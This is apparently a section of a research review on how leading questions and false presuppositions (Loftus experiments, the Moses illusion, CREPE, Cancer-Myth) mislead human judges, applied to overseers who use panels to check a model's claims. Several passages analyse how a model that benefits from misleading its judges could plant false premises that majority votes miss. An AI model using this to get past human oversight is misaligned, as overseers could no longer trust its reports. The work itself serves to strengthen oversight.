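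Successive sub-questions to one judge are therefore not separate checks. If a judge has already answered "How much did the second test reduce the error?", a later "yes" to "Did the laboratory run a second test?" may only repeat what the first question assumed. In Loftus's fourth experiment, the direct question produced 8.4% false reports from people who had read nothing misleading and 29.2% from people who had, so the direct question was about three and a half times as likely to fail as a check after misleading text. Judges who still have the log open should do better than witnesses relying on memory, if they look at it again.

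Asking more questions about the same step can mislead judges further if the questions repeat a false detail. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifty years of such research, describes a 1996 experiment in which Mitchell and Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and a police chase and asked questions that introduced false details either once or three times. Three exposures misled people more than one, especially when the exposures were in different modalities. A long argument broken into sub-questions could easily mention "the second test" in a dozen of them. The review also reports that people accept misinformation more readily when it comes long after the event, possibly because they are less able to notice that it conflicts with what they saw.

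Selecting judges with good memories may not help. According to the review, people who scored higher on intelligence tests were harder to mislead in one set of studies, but people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives accepted misinformation as often as anyone else.

A simpler precaution is to ask the direct question of judges who have not seen the leading one. Asking it first might also help, though none of these experiments tried that order. Even a direct question may make later false reports more likely. Loftus's second group gave 15.6% false reports, compared with 8.4% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

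### Chatbots that answer back

Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot can react to what a witness writes. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Loftus, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. A control group of 50 went straight to a memory test. The other three groups of 50 first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers came on foot. One group answered the questions in an online form, and another in a chat window that went on to the next question without comment. The third used a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on every answer. On the misleading questions, it was instructed to confirm the false version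 as well as the true one, and to add detail.

| Interviewer | False memories at once | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that comments on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five items, averaged over participants, not shares of people. The commenting chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either the form or the fixed-script chatbot. Those two did not differ significantly, so the chat window alone probably doesn't explain the effect. A week later, the gap between the commenting chatbot and the control group had shrunk from about 26 points to 16, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled. That group had already answered direct questions about the absent things once, which may have contributed. As with Loftus's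 29.2%, we can't tell from the average of 36.4% whether the rate for any single item exceeded one half.

One exchange matters more to an overseer than the averages. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the chatbot asked about "the robber with the tattoo". The participant replied that they weren't sure there was such a robber. The chatbot answered that this did not match the records, that a tattoo was easy to miss, and that few people had observed this detail. In the memory test afterwards, the participant reported seeing a tattoo. The chatbot had talked the participant out of doubting a false presupposition. To prevent this, an overseer would need to save a judge's first reply and read it before the model can respond.

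Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the commenting chatbot as in the control group. This difference may reflect more people having false memories rather than greater confidence in them. Confidence in a false memory was scored from 1 to 3, but the control group averaged 0.475, so the average must include people who had no false memory and scored zero.

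In the 2024 experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to reinforce mistakes. The experiment is evidence of how such feedback can affect a witness, but we can infer little from it about how newer models behave without those instructions.

A follow-up is closer to oversight in one respect, because its participants had to remember a document. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Four of the five groups then either read an honest or misleading summary of it or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that each group had 36 people, and that the test had ten questions about the article's real points and five about the false ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered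 the most false points and the fewest true ones.

It is less clear whether the misleading summary increased false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it did, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. The chatbot in this study mixed false points in with true ones and did not question witnesses, so the results concern misinformation in general more than presuppositions.

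### Questions from the defendant's lawyer

Dodd and Bradshaw thought the earlier experiments were odd because the questions had no named source, which gave the witnesses no reason to suspect a motive. In ordinary life, people know who is asking. The researchers therefore gave a third group the same misleading questions about the collision, with a note saying that the lawyer for the driver who caused it had prepared the questions. Two days later, this group reported an average of 0.54 of the four absent things. The group with no named source reported 0.94, and the control group, whose questions presupposed nothing false, reported 0.43.

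In a second experiment, 111 high-school students read an account of the accident that mentioned three things not in the slides. Those who believed it came from a bystander later reported an average of 1.11 of the three, and those who believed it came from the driver at fault reported 0.78. A control group, who read a bystander's account without the false details, reported 0.58.

The averages suggest that the suspect source reduced the effect by about 80% in the first experiment and 60% in the second, but did not cancel it. Dodd and Bradshaw write that it did cancel the effect, because its groups did not differ significantly from the controls. They acknowledge that students who see the word "lawyer" may just become cautious about saying yes. However, all the groups said yes about equally often to the harmless questions, including those about things that really were in the slides, which counts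 against that explanation.

Besides naming a source, the lawyer's note told students to "consider the source of these questions" and still answer as accurately as they could, so some of the benefit may have come from the warning. The distinction hardly matters for an overseer, who can tell the judges both that the model under examination wrote the question and that it may have reasons to mislead them.

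Such a note could make each judge less likely to accept the false premise. If distrust removed 60% to 80% of the wording's effect on reports of the woman with the carriage, false reports of her would fall from 54% to between 32% and 37%, and a large panel would correctly conclude that she was not there. This estimate applies a reduction found in one experiment to another, and all these students had seen the events themselves. For judges who see only the sub-question and one sentence of the report, distrust could at most lead them to say that they cannot tell.

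## The Moses question: an error most people make while knowing the answer

Loftus's witnesses had to compare each question with their fading memory of a film they had seen once. General-knowledge questions remove that difficulty. "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" presupposes that Moses took animals on the Ark, although in the Bible it was Noah. Most people answer "two", and many of them can name Noah when asked who built the Ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, in which people miss a wrong but related word even though they know the right one. These people resemble the judge who has the laboratory's log open and still answers "about 30%". They can object more easily than the judge, by answering "none", and Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, mega-Moses, and Armstrong illusions*, treat "zero" as the correct reply.

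Erickson and Mattson first documented the illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable and checked that participants knew the relevant facts. On four distorted questions, people gave the answer to the undistorted version 52.3% of the time. When the researchers turned the questions into true-or-false statements ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"), the error rate fell to 26.5%.

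Later accounts disagree about their third experiment, which tested other wrong names. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, again give 52.3% for every name related in meaning to the right one. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, gives 35.8% for the basic version, 33.2% for names chosen for similar meaning and 13.5% for names chosen for similar sound. Büttner's figures look more reliable, because Büttner also gives the four separate rates behind the 13.5%, and they average to that number. Neither account gives a rate for the ark question alone. The 52.3% is an average over four questions, so it isn't the share of people who missed Moses.

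The 13.5% is the average of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%. As with Loftus's five absent things, the average is low even though a majority would probably get one item wrong.

### Why people accept Moses and reject Nixon

The leading explanation is partial matching. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) write that a person reading a question compares its terms with something stored in memory to retrieve the answer. People rarely hear a question in the same words in which they learned the fact, so memory would be useless if it required an exact match. They accept a term if it overlaps enough with the rest of the sentence, and how much is enough depends on the situation. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" all lead to the story of the flood. Moses overlaps enough with Noah for the reader to retrieve "two", because both are male leaders from the Bible, while Richard Nixon,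 a modern politician, does not overlap enough.

People can also miss a wrong name because it sounds like the right one. Shafto and MacKay asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. According to Büttner's table, participants responded correctly to 67% of questions in which the wrong name was related to the right one in meaning, 77% in which it was related in sound, and 91% in which it was unrelated. In a second experiment, they responded correctly to 51% of questions in which the name was related in both ways.

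The words around an error also affect whether people notice it. Reder and Kusbit (1991) varied how many terms in a question pointed to the right answer. Among people asked to catch distortions, correct responses fell from 61.7% with few such terms to 42.1% with many. The error in "How much did the second test reduce the error?" should be hard to notice for the same reason. Laboratories, tests and errors belong together, and every word in the question except "second" matches the log.

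Reder and Kusbit also tested three other explanations, which Kamas and colleagues summarise. One is that people skip the wrong word when they read. But when participants read the questions one word at a time, they took at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it. Another is that people fail to retrieve the fact, so the researchers had participants study the facts beforehand ("Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark"). Participants then answered faster and more accurately, but they didn't catch more distortions. This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to solve the problem by having judges read the laboratory's log first. Judges who have never seen the log still need to read it, but it may help them more with the arithmetic than with noticing a false presupposition.

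The last rival explanation is that people notice the error and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant, like Stalnaker's Bob with the baby. Reder and Kusbit told one group to ignore small errors and answer the gist of each question, and told another to take the questions literally and reply "can't say" to distorted ones. If people notice errors first and then overlook them, the literal task should be easier, but it was slower and produced more mistakes. Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this argument assumes people remember and follow their instructions. They instead put the objection on the screen as one of four answers to every question, so that objecting was no harder or ruder than choosing any other answer. In their first experiment, 98 German students still gave the illusory answer to 49% of distorted questions. Some people may notice the error and let it go, but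 politeness can't account for most of the failures.

### A quick answer, then an unhurried one

*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. In its first experiment, 100 American adults answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half sound and half distorted. Participants read in the instructions that some questions were impossible to answer, and saw an example about Barack Obama's oldest son, who does not exist. Each question had four options, which for the ark question were "two", "three", "This question can't be answered in this form" and "Don't know".

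Participants answered every question twice. The first time, they had five seconds to answer while keeping a pattern of crosses in mind, which left them little attention for reflection. Then the question appeared again, and they could take as long as they liked. The second experiment repeated this with 100 new people, a four-second limit and a harder pattern.

| Correct responses | First experiment, quick | First experiment, unhurried | Second experiment, quick | Second experiment, unhurried |
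|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted questions | 20.4% | 35.9% | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| Sound questions | 89.1% | 92% | 85.9% | 90.8% |

The results on sound questions suggest that most people knew the facts. Some who missed an error may not have known the right name, but Speckmann and Unkelbach found that excluding such cases made little difference. They asked 200 people open questions afterwards, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark, and discarded every response where the person didn't know the answer. The share of illusory answers fell only from 54% to 52%.

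When people got a distorted question wrong, they mostly gave the same wrong answer. In the first experiment, 86% of the mistaken quick answers were the answer to the undistorted question, 5.3% were the other wrong answer, and 8.7% were "Don't know". Across both experiments, 56% of the unhurried responses to distorted questions were that same illusory answer, so it would outnumber the objection even if the overseer counted each answer separately.

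In the first experiment, people corrected about one in five of their quick mistakes when given time to think. They were wrong both times on 62.9% of distorted questions, wrong at first but then right on 16.7%, and right from the start on 19.2%. Beucler and colleagues conclude that catching the error doesn't always take deliberation, and that many of those who catch it do so at once.

Seeing the question twice does not seem to have helped by itself. A separate group of 50 people answered each question once, with no time limit, and got 63.9% of all the questions right, compared with 64.9% for the final answers of people who had given a quick answer first. If an overseer can pay for two minutes of a judge's time, one slow answer is probably as useful as a quick answer followed by a second look.

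### Putting 35.9% to a vote

Suppose that every judge objects to every false presupposition 35.9% of the time, and that they err independently. The chance that at least three judges in a panel of five object is

10 × 0.359³ × 0.641² + 5 × 0.359⁴ × 0.641 + 0.359⁵ = 0.249.

A panel of five is therefore right about 25% of the time, less often than a single judge, and a panel of 101 is right about 0.2% of the time.

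This calculation uses the same detection rate for all 20 questions. Beucler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how much questions and people vary. They measured the variation in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a correct response divided by the chance of a wrong one) and assumed that it follows a bell curve. For distorted questions, the model's estimates combine to give a standard deviation of about 0.86 between questions and 1.79 between people. With an average detection rate of 35.9%, roughly one distorted question in seven would then draw an objection from most people. A panel of 101 would get a correct majority on about 15% of the questions instead of 0.2%, and adding judges would not help with the rest. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 questions and on the shape of the curve, but it is a better guide than the single rate.

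Barton and Sanford (1993) showed how much wording can affect the detection rate. Their participants read a short passage about an accident and then answered a question about where to bury people who were still alive. According to Büttner's table, 60% noticed the problem when the question called these people "survivors", but only 17.5% did when it called them "injured", "wounded" or "maimed". Injured people are alive too, but the word only presupposes this. At those rates, a majority of 101 independent judges would object to the first wording about 98% of the time and to the second almost never.

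The setting also mattered. In another of their experiments, 26% to 46% of people noticed the problem when the survivors had been in a plane crash, and 73% to 93% noticed it when they had been in a bicycle crash. Presumably people expect burials after a plane crash, much as Loftus's students expected a woman to be pushing the baby carriage.

### Some judges catch far more than others

The single rate also hides differences between judges. Across sound and distorted questions together, people varied more than questions did in the first experiment (standard deviations of 1.30 and 0.84), the second (1.04 and 0.71) and a third (1.24 and 0.54). In the first experiment, the extra difficulty caused by the distortion varied about as much between people as between questions (0.86 and 0.87).

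A simple count also shows, without the model, that people differ in how often they detect distortions. In the first experiment, 21 of the 100 participants never objected to a distorted question in their unhurried answers. After the researchers dropped trials in which a participant missed the deadline or forgot the pattern, each person had about eight distorted questions left. If everyone had the same detection rate of 35.9%, only about three people would have missed all of them.

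These differences don't change the result if the overseer draws a new random panel for each question, but they matter if the overseer can choose the judges. By the model's estimates, about 30% of people would catch a typical distorted question more often than not, and someone one standard deviation above the average would catch it about 70% of the time. A large panel of such people would usually be right.

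The overseer could look for good detectors by mixing in questions whose premises are known to be false. The mix would also need sound questions, since a person who objects to everything also catches every error. None of these experiments tested a panel selected in this way. According to Büttner's summary of Hannon and Daneman (2001), people's access to their own knowledge best predicted whether they would catch closely related wrong words, and working memory mattered more when the rest of the question strongly suggested the answer.

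### Doubt among people who get it wrong

Beucler and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For the quick answers in the first experiment, people who missed the distortion averaged 72.1%, compared with 90.3% for people who correctly answered a sound question. In the second experiment, the averages were 70.7% and 87%. People who caught the distortion were about as confident as those who correctly answered a sound question, averaging 93.7% and 88.3% in the two experiments. Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question therefore often has some sense that something is wrong, even with only a few seconds to answer and a pattern of crosses to remember.

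A voting rule that takes account of confidence could use this doubt, but the doubt may be weakest on the questions that deceive the most people, where the overseer needs it most. In the first experiment, people who erred were more confident on the questions that deceived more people. The second experiment showed no significant effect of this kind. In the third, confidence in wrong answers again rose with the strength of the illusion from question to question, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers left out the "Don't know" responses. When they deliberately used weaker wrong names, such as Goliath instead of Moses, confidence in the wrong answers hardly changed (73.4%, against 74.3% for the stronger names).

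Most of the doubt also came from people who went on to correct themselves. Those who were wrong both times had been only slightly less confident in their quick answers than people answering sound questions, and in the first experiment that difference, too, was no longer significant once "Don't know" responses were excluded. An overseer who collects only final answers therefore sees errors from people who had less doubt to begin with, because the most doubtful of the mistaken judges have already changed their answers.

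### Pay, expertise and awkward print

Everyone in these experiments knew that some of the questions were faulty, so a general warning isn't enough to prevent the error. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether money would help in two experiments with 613 students in total. Some students gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a student could earn €12 on top of a flat €4.

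Out of 20 distorted questions, students without the bonus gave the illusory answer to 8.92 on average, and students with the higher bonus to 7.78. Most of this drop came from more "don't know" answers, which rose from 1.75 to 2.37. Correct objections rose only from 8.75 to 9.13, a difference that could easily be chance. An overseer who pays judges for accuracy would therefore get more abstentions, which may be useful as a sign of doubt, but hardly any more objections.

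Speckmann and Unkelbach list other things that weaken the illusion: expertise (Cantor and Marsh, 2017), text that is harder to process (Song and Schwarz, 2008) and a fishy smell (Lee, Kim and Schwarz, 2015). The smell apparently works because people associate it with suspicion. That explanation fits Dodd and Bradshaw's finding that witnesses resisted misleading questions better when they thought a lawyer had written them.

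A remedy that reduces misses can still leave a majority vote unreliable if the detection rate stays below one half. Raising the rate from 35.9% to one half would require preventing at least 22% of the misses. A remedy that prevented 15% would help a single judge, but a large panel would still be almost certain to fail on that question. Expertise has a further drawback in oversight, where people often turn to panels because nobody available knows as much about the task as the model does.

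Missing an error can also lead to mistakes later. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found in 2010 that people who had seen distorted questions did worse on later open questions about the same facts. A psychologist writing in The Conversation also describes how people miss an error they could have corrected and then use the false information elsewhere. Loftus found that leading questions can spoil witnesses' later answers, and this risk therefore extends to facts that people have known for years.

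### Checking the question without answering it

In early results, drawing attention to the wrong word seemed to help people notice the error. Brédart and Docquier (1989) gave people French statements to verify. According to Büttner's table, people missed 13.5% of the errors when the wrong word was underlined and in capitals, and 31.7% when another word was. But an overseer can't underline the wrong word without knowing which one it is.

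Kamas and colleagues also doubted that emphasis makes people more perceptive. In their first experiment, 29 students studied the facts beforehand, with "NOAH", "TWO" or nothing in capitals. Those who studied "NOAH" later caught 75% of the distortions on those questions, compared with 63% for "TWO" and 70% for no capitals. They also objected to more of the undistorted questions. A person who becomes readier to object will catch more errors and raise more false alarms, even if their ability to tell good questions from bad hasn't changed. When the researchers separated ability from readiness, the differences in ability were not significant.

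The second experiment by Kamas and colleagues is more promising for an overseer. One group answered questions as usual and replied "can't say" to distorted ones. The other group only pressed a button to label each question "distorted" or "normal". The researchers suspected that the search for an answer competes with the search for errors, and that people respond with whichever finishes first. Counting only questions whose facts participants knew, the group that also answered caught 40% of the distortions and the group that only checked caught 62%, according to Büttner's table.

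Treating each average as one rate that all judges share, the majority vote responds to the various changes as follows:

| Change | Detection rate | Five judges right | 101 judges right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried instead of quick answer | 20% → 36% | 6% → 25% | under 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Bonus of 30 cents an answer | 44% → 46% | 38% → 42% | 10% → 19% |
| Less closely related wrong word | 30% → 47% | 16% → 45% | under 0.1% → 29% |
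| Checking without answering | 40% → 62% | 32% → 72% | 2% → 99% |

The third row comes from the third experiment by Beucler and colleagues. People could take as long as they liked, and the questions used either strong impostors like Moses or weaker ones like Goliath. Even with the weaker ones, most people failed to object. An overseer also can't switch to weaker impostors if the model chooses the words.

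Only the last change raises the detection rate above one half. The calculation has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the rate for some questions will still be below one half. Büttner notes that the gain seems to involve readiness to object, and with only two buttons, someone pressing at random would catch half the distortions. The students also saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer could not provide.

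For a majority vote, though, readiness to object can be enough on its own. The vote gives the right result if more than half the judges object to a faulty question and fewer than half object to a sound one. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's two experiments with money, students objected to about 11% of the sound questions, so judges could become much more suspicious before a majority rejected sound questions.

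A Dutch experiment suggests that instructions can achieve some of this. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked people to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. According to Büttner's table, people missed 32.9% of the distortions when told to weigh speed and accuracy equally, and 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy. The participants were looking for faulty wording and already knew the relevant facts, so the benefit may not extend to judges who have not seen the log.

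## Annotators told to look for false presuppositions

Researchers who test language models on faulty questions need people to label which questions are faulty. Finding the false presupposition is these annotators' whole task, so they don't have to notice it while answering the question. But the questions cover topics as varied as power stations and cancer treatment, so annotators often don't know the relevant facts, unlike most people who missed the error in the Moses question.

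### Two annotators and a Reddit comment

Yu, Min and colleagues (2023) collected 8,466 questions for *CREPE* from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The most popular reply explained that power plants don't store it, because the grid balances supply and demand. According to the final labels, 26% of the questions contain a false presupposition.

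In *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), annotators saw each question with its most upvoted comment. They discarded subjective and uninformative material, then decided whether the comment pointed out a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and the correction. The instructions, printed in the preprint, told them to assume that the comment was correct. Their task was therefore closer to recognising a correction than to finding a mistake. In a sample of 50 questions with false presuppositions, 68% of the comments contained a cue such as a negation, "actually" or "You are mistaken".

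Two annotators labelled each question independently, both from a pool who had passed a qualifying test. If they differed, a third person labelled it and the majority decided. The first two agreed on 75% of questions, and Yu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

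With these figures, chance agreement is about 56%. If the annotators chose between only two labels, both saw a false presupposition in about 20% of questions, neither did in about 55%, and they disagreed on the other 25%. So when at least one annotator saw a false presupposition, the other agreed less than half the time, even though both had the same comment.

### Why annotators split

The annotators disagreed about the question "How do executives hold board of director positions at multiple fortune 500 companies?" The top commenter replied that boards meet only occasionally and leave daily business to the chief executive. The person asking may have believed that directors run a company day to day, or may only have wondered how busy people find time for the meetings. So two annotators who know exactly how boards work can still disagree about whether the question presupposes anything false.

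Other disagreements are about the facts. One person asked why 78% of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. A 2019 news report gives that figure, but a 2022 report gives 58%, so the label depends on which report the annotator finds.

Yu and colleagues also had two people label 186 questions without the comments. They could search the web, except for Reddit and the question site Quora. The researchers then sorted 44 of their errors by cause, and the causes fall into these groups:

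| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Debatable: the question was ambiguous (15), or the false premise was too minor to need correcting (4) | 19 |
| Facts: the person found no evidence (5), or sources contradicted each other (10) | 15 |
| The person made a labelling mistake | 5 |
| The official label was wrong | 5 |

People may overlook false premises more often than it appears. Overlooking looks rare because only the labelling mistakes could include it, but the official labels come from the comments. If the commenter and the annotator both overlooked a false premise, the annotator's answer counted as correct.

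More annotators or better records can't settle the debatable questions. A vote on those questions only shows which reading is more common, which an overseer doesn't need to know. She can instead ask the judges directly whether directors run the company day to day, and the answer will be useful whatever the original question presupposed.

### Agreeing on the wrong label

Suppose 90% of annotators miss a particular false premise, and their errors are independent. Two annotators will then give the same label 82% of the time, including the 81% of the time when both are wrong. *CREPE* brings in a third annotator only when the first two disagree, so nobody rechecks a premise that both missed. The result is the same as a majority vote of three. If 40% of annotators would catch a false premise, the final label will be right about 35% of the time.

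Kappa has the same problem because it also compares annotators only with each other. If they all flagged a question only when the comment contained an obvious cue, their kappa would be a perfect 1, but they would miss about a third of the false presuppositions.

In one case, the instructions guaranteed a doubtful label. A user asked, "Why aren't helicopters used to rescue hikers and remove bodies from Mt. Everest?" The top commenter accepted the premise and explained that the air is too thin, so *CREPE* labels the question as sound. Yu and colleagues later noticed that Wikipedia describes helicopter flights on Everest, and concluded that the premise was false. Adding more annotators would not have changed the label if they had followed the instructions.

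The quality control may also have discouraged annotators from disagreeing. According to the preprint, annotators were removed if validators rejected more than 10% of their labels, but the validators reviewed only disagreements. An annotator who flagged a false presupposition that their partner had missed therefore risked a rejection they would have avoided by missing it too.

### What an outside check adds

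The Wikipedia passage added information that neither the commenter nor the annotators had used. A later reader's correction can do the same. In the test on 186 questions, people who had the top comment scored 85.1 out of 100, and people who had to search the web scored 70.9. The score, macro-F1, averages performance on faulty and sound questions and penalises both misses and false alarms. Some of the gain is circular, since the official labels came from the same comments. But 70.9 is low for people who could search the web, given that a small language model trained on *CREPE* reached 66.9 with only the question's text.

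An overseer can't work out a detection rate from the 70.9. With a quarter of the questions faulty, people who catch 43% of the false presuppositions and wrongly flag 6% of the sound questions would score about 71, and so would people who catch 80% and wrongly flag 28%. A majority vote needs judges who catch more than half of the false presuppositions, and only the second group does.

For *Cancer-Myth*, a dataset of patients' questions, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 994 myths about cancer treatment and had language models write questions that took them for granted. They kept the questions that a model answered without correcting the myth. Cancer physicians then reviewed 888 of these, checking whether each contained a false presupposition and whether the proposed correction was medically sound. The physicians rejected about a third, leaving 585.

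In one rejected question, the parents of a three-year-old with eye cancer were planning surgery to remove the eye, and asked how to prepare him for "this inevitable change". The model that wrote the question had listed its false presupposition as being that surgery was the only treatment. The physicians pointed out that the family seemed to have settled on surgery already, so the question didn't have to assume there were no other treatments. Here, too, the dispute was over what a question presupposes, and medical knowledge alone could not resolve it. Zhu and colleagues report how closely physicians agreed when they rated answers to patients, but not how often they agreed in this review.

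The physicians were checking presuppositions that a model had already listed. Their checks remove false alarms but don't show how many false premises an expert would find unaided. Experts also introduce false premises themselves. Yu and colleagues examined 48 unanswerable questions that specialists in language processing had asked about research papers, and found false presuppositions in a quarter of them. One specialist asked, "How many annotators participated?" about a paper describing a dataset that a program had built without any annotators. As with the question about the second laboratory test, the specialist asked for a number and took the doubtful part for granted.

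### Listing the presuppositions first

In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) proposed that a system handle such questions by listing what the question presupposes, checking each presupposition, and explaining any that fail. The question in their title presupposes that some linguist invented the lightbulb, which the system can check without naming anyone. They estimate that presuppositions nobody can verify account for about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a widely used dataset. Adding the list of presuppositions and the check results to an existing question-answering system improved it only modestly.

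For the water report, a complete list would include "There was a second test", and an overseer could then ask judges directly whether there was one.

### Language models as a first filter

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27.2% of the false presuppositions in *Cancer-Myth*, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. Those models are now old, but a newer one did little better when it simply answered the questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 faulty and 100 sound questions from the dataset. These are its results without any documents to consult:

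| Method | Faulty questions fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| List the presuppositions and check each one | 57% | 63% |
| Use a prompt tuned on faulty and sound questions | 50% | 96% |
| Use a prompt tuned on faulty questions only | 97% | 21% |
| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% |

Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers. Wang and colleagues compared its grades with those of three graduate students on other datasets, but not on this one, which needs medical expertise.

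The model did much better on (QA)², a dataset of real search queries. *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) reports that its evaluation set has 570 questions, half of them with false presuppositions. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 82% of the faulty questions and answered 99% of the sound ones normally. The gap is probably due largely to Zhu and colleagues keeping only questions that had already fooled a model. An overseer has to expect such questions if the model being examined writes them and benefits when their false presuppositions go unnoticed.

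Methods that caught more false presuppositions usually also challenged more true ones. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. When they weighted the scores by that share, answering directly scored best. On *Cancer-Myth*, though, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question ties with it, and both average about 4.65 out of 5 across the four document settings. An overseer would also weight the scores differently, because a false alarm leads her to check the records, while a missed false premise can lead her to accept a false conclusion.

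If 13% of questions are faulty, as before, about 70% of those challenged under the prompt tuned on both kinds would be faulty. An overseer could look into every challenged question, but half the faulty ones would go unchallenged, so she would still need people to check the rest. Deciding first whether a question contains a false assumption catches far more of the faulty ones, but only about 13% of the challenged questions would be faulty, no better than picking questions at random.

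Wang and colleagues blame the false alarms on fact-checking. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash correctly stated presuppositions from *Cancer-Myth* and let it search the web, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. The prompt allowed only "true" or "false". A third option for uncertain cases might help, as it would for human judges. For the water report, "I can find no second test in the log" is a good reason to alert the overseer if the filter has the log.

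The model's misses seem to come more from listing presuppositions than from checking them. Without documents, it rejected 93% of the false presuppositions when the researchers supplied them, but it fully corrected only 57% of the questions when it had to list the presuppositions itself. Some of the difference may come from how it wrote the final answer. Still, people may need to add to the model's list before anyone checks it.

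More reasoning by the model has mixed effects. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell across five levels of increasingly strong presupposition. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 8B, whose accuracy fell from 80.0% at the weakest level to 55.2% at the strongest with reasoning on, and from 74.7% to 36.5% with it off. But in Wang and colleagues' fact-checking test on *Cancer-Myth*, reasoning lowered the share of true premises that Gemini 3 Flash accepted with web search from 31% to 21%. A filter may also miss the same false premises as the model that wrote the question, especially if the two are closely related.

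## Counting the votes differently: minority objections, predictions, confidence and discussion

In the Moses experiments, about 36% of unhurried answers to distorted questions were objections. A majority vote discards those objections. An overseer can count the same answers by other rules, some of which let a minority win when it knows something the rest have missed.

### An answer more popular than people expect

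Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, perhaps because they remember only that it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who say no probably also know that the capital is Harrisburg. According to figures from McCoy in RetailWire, a third of one group of MIT students answered correctly, and the group seems to have expected only about 23% to do so.

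The remedy is to have each person vote yes or no and then predict what percentage of the others will vote yes. The organiser averages the predictions, compares the average with the actual vote, and picks whichever answer got more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues call this the "surprisingly popular" answer. People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who say no expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, the actual vote falls short, and "no" wins. When the same people judge whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, "yes" gets more votes than predicted, and the rule agrees with the majority.

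The argument for the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes in a world where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would say yes in a world where it is. The majority says yes either way, so no one can tell from the majority verdict which world is real. Suppose also that people know these two percentages but don't know which world they live in. Their predictions of the yes vote will fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual 60% will be below the average prediction, and if it is, the actual 90% will be above it.

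The rule requires an answer to get more votes where it is true than where it is false, and the average prediction to fall between those two levels. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for a very large group of ideal reasoners, it then picks the best answer the evidence allows. It can also work when people predict less carefully. If everyone predicts the vote in the world they believe in, the 60% who say yes predict 90% and the 40% who say no predict 60%. The average is 78%, still above the actual 60%. But people who find the task too hard and guess an even split pull the result back towards the majority's answer.

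The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, using groups of 12 to 51 people. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general trivia. For most trivia questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

In another test, art professionals judged whether twentieth-century artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from a half to about a quarter.

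### Predicting objections to the second test

The items in those tests were all true-or-false statements, pictures of skin lesions or artworks, and none was a question with a false presupposition. Voters shown "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" were asked directly whether the false claim was true, whereas the question "How far is Pennsylvania's capital, Philadelphia, from New York?" would have presupposed it. The measured gains therefore don't show how well the rule would work on a question like "How much did the second test reduce the error?"

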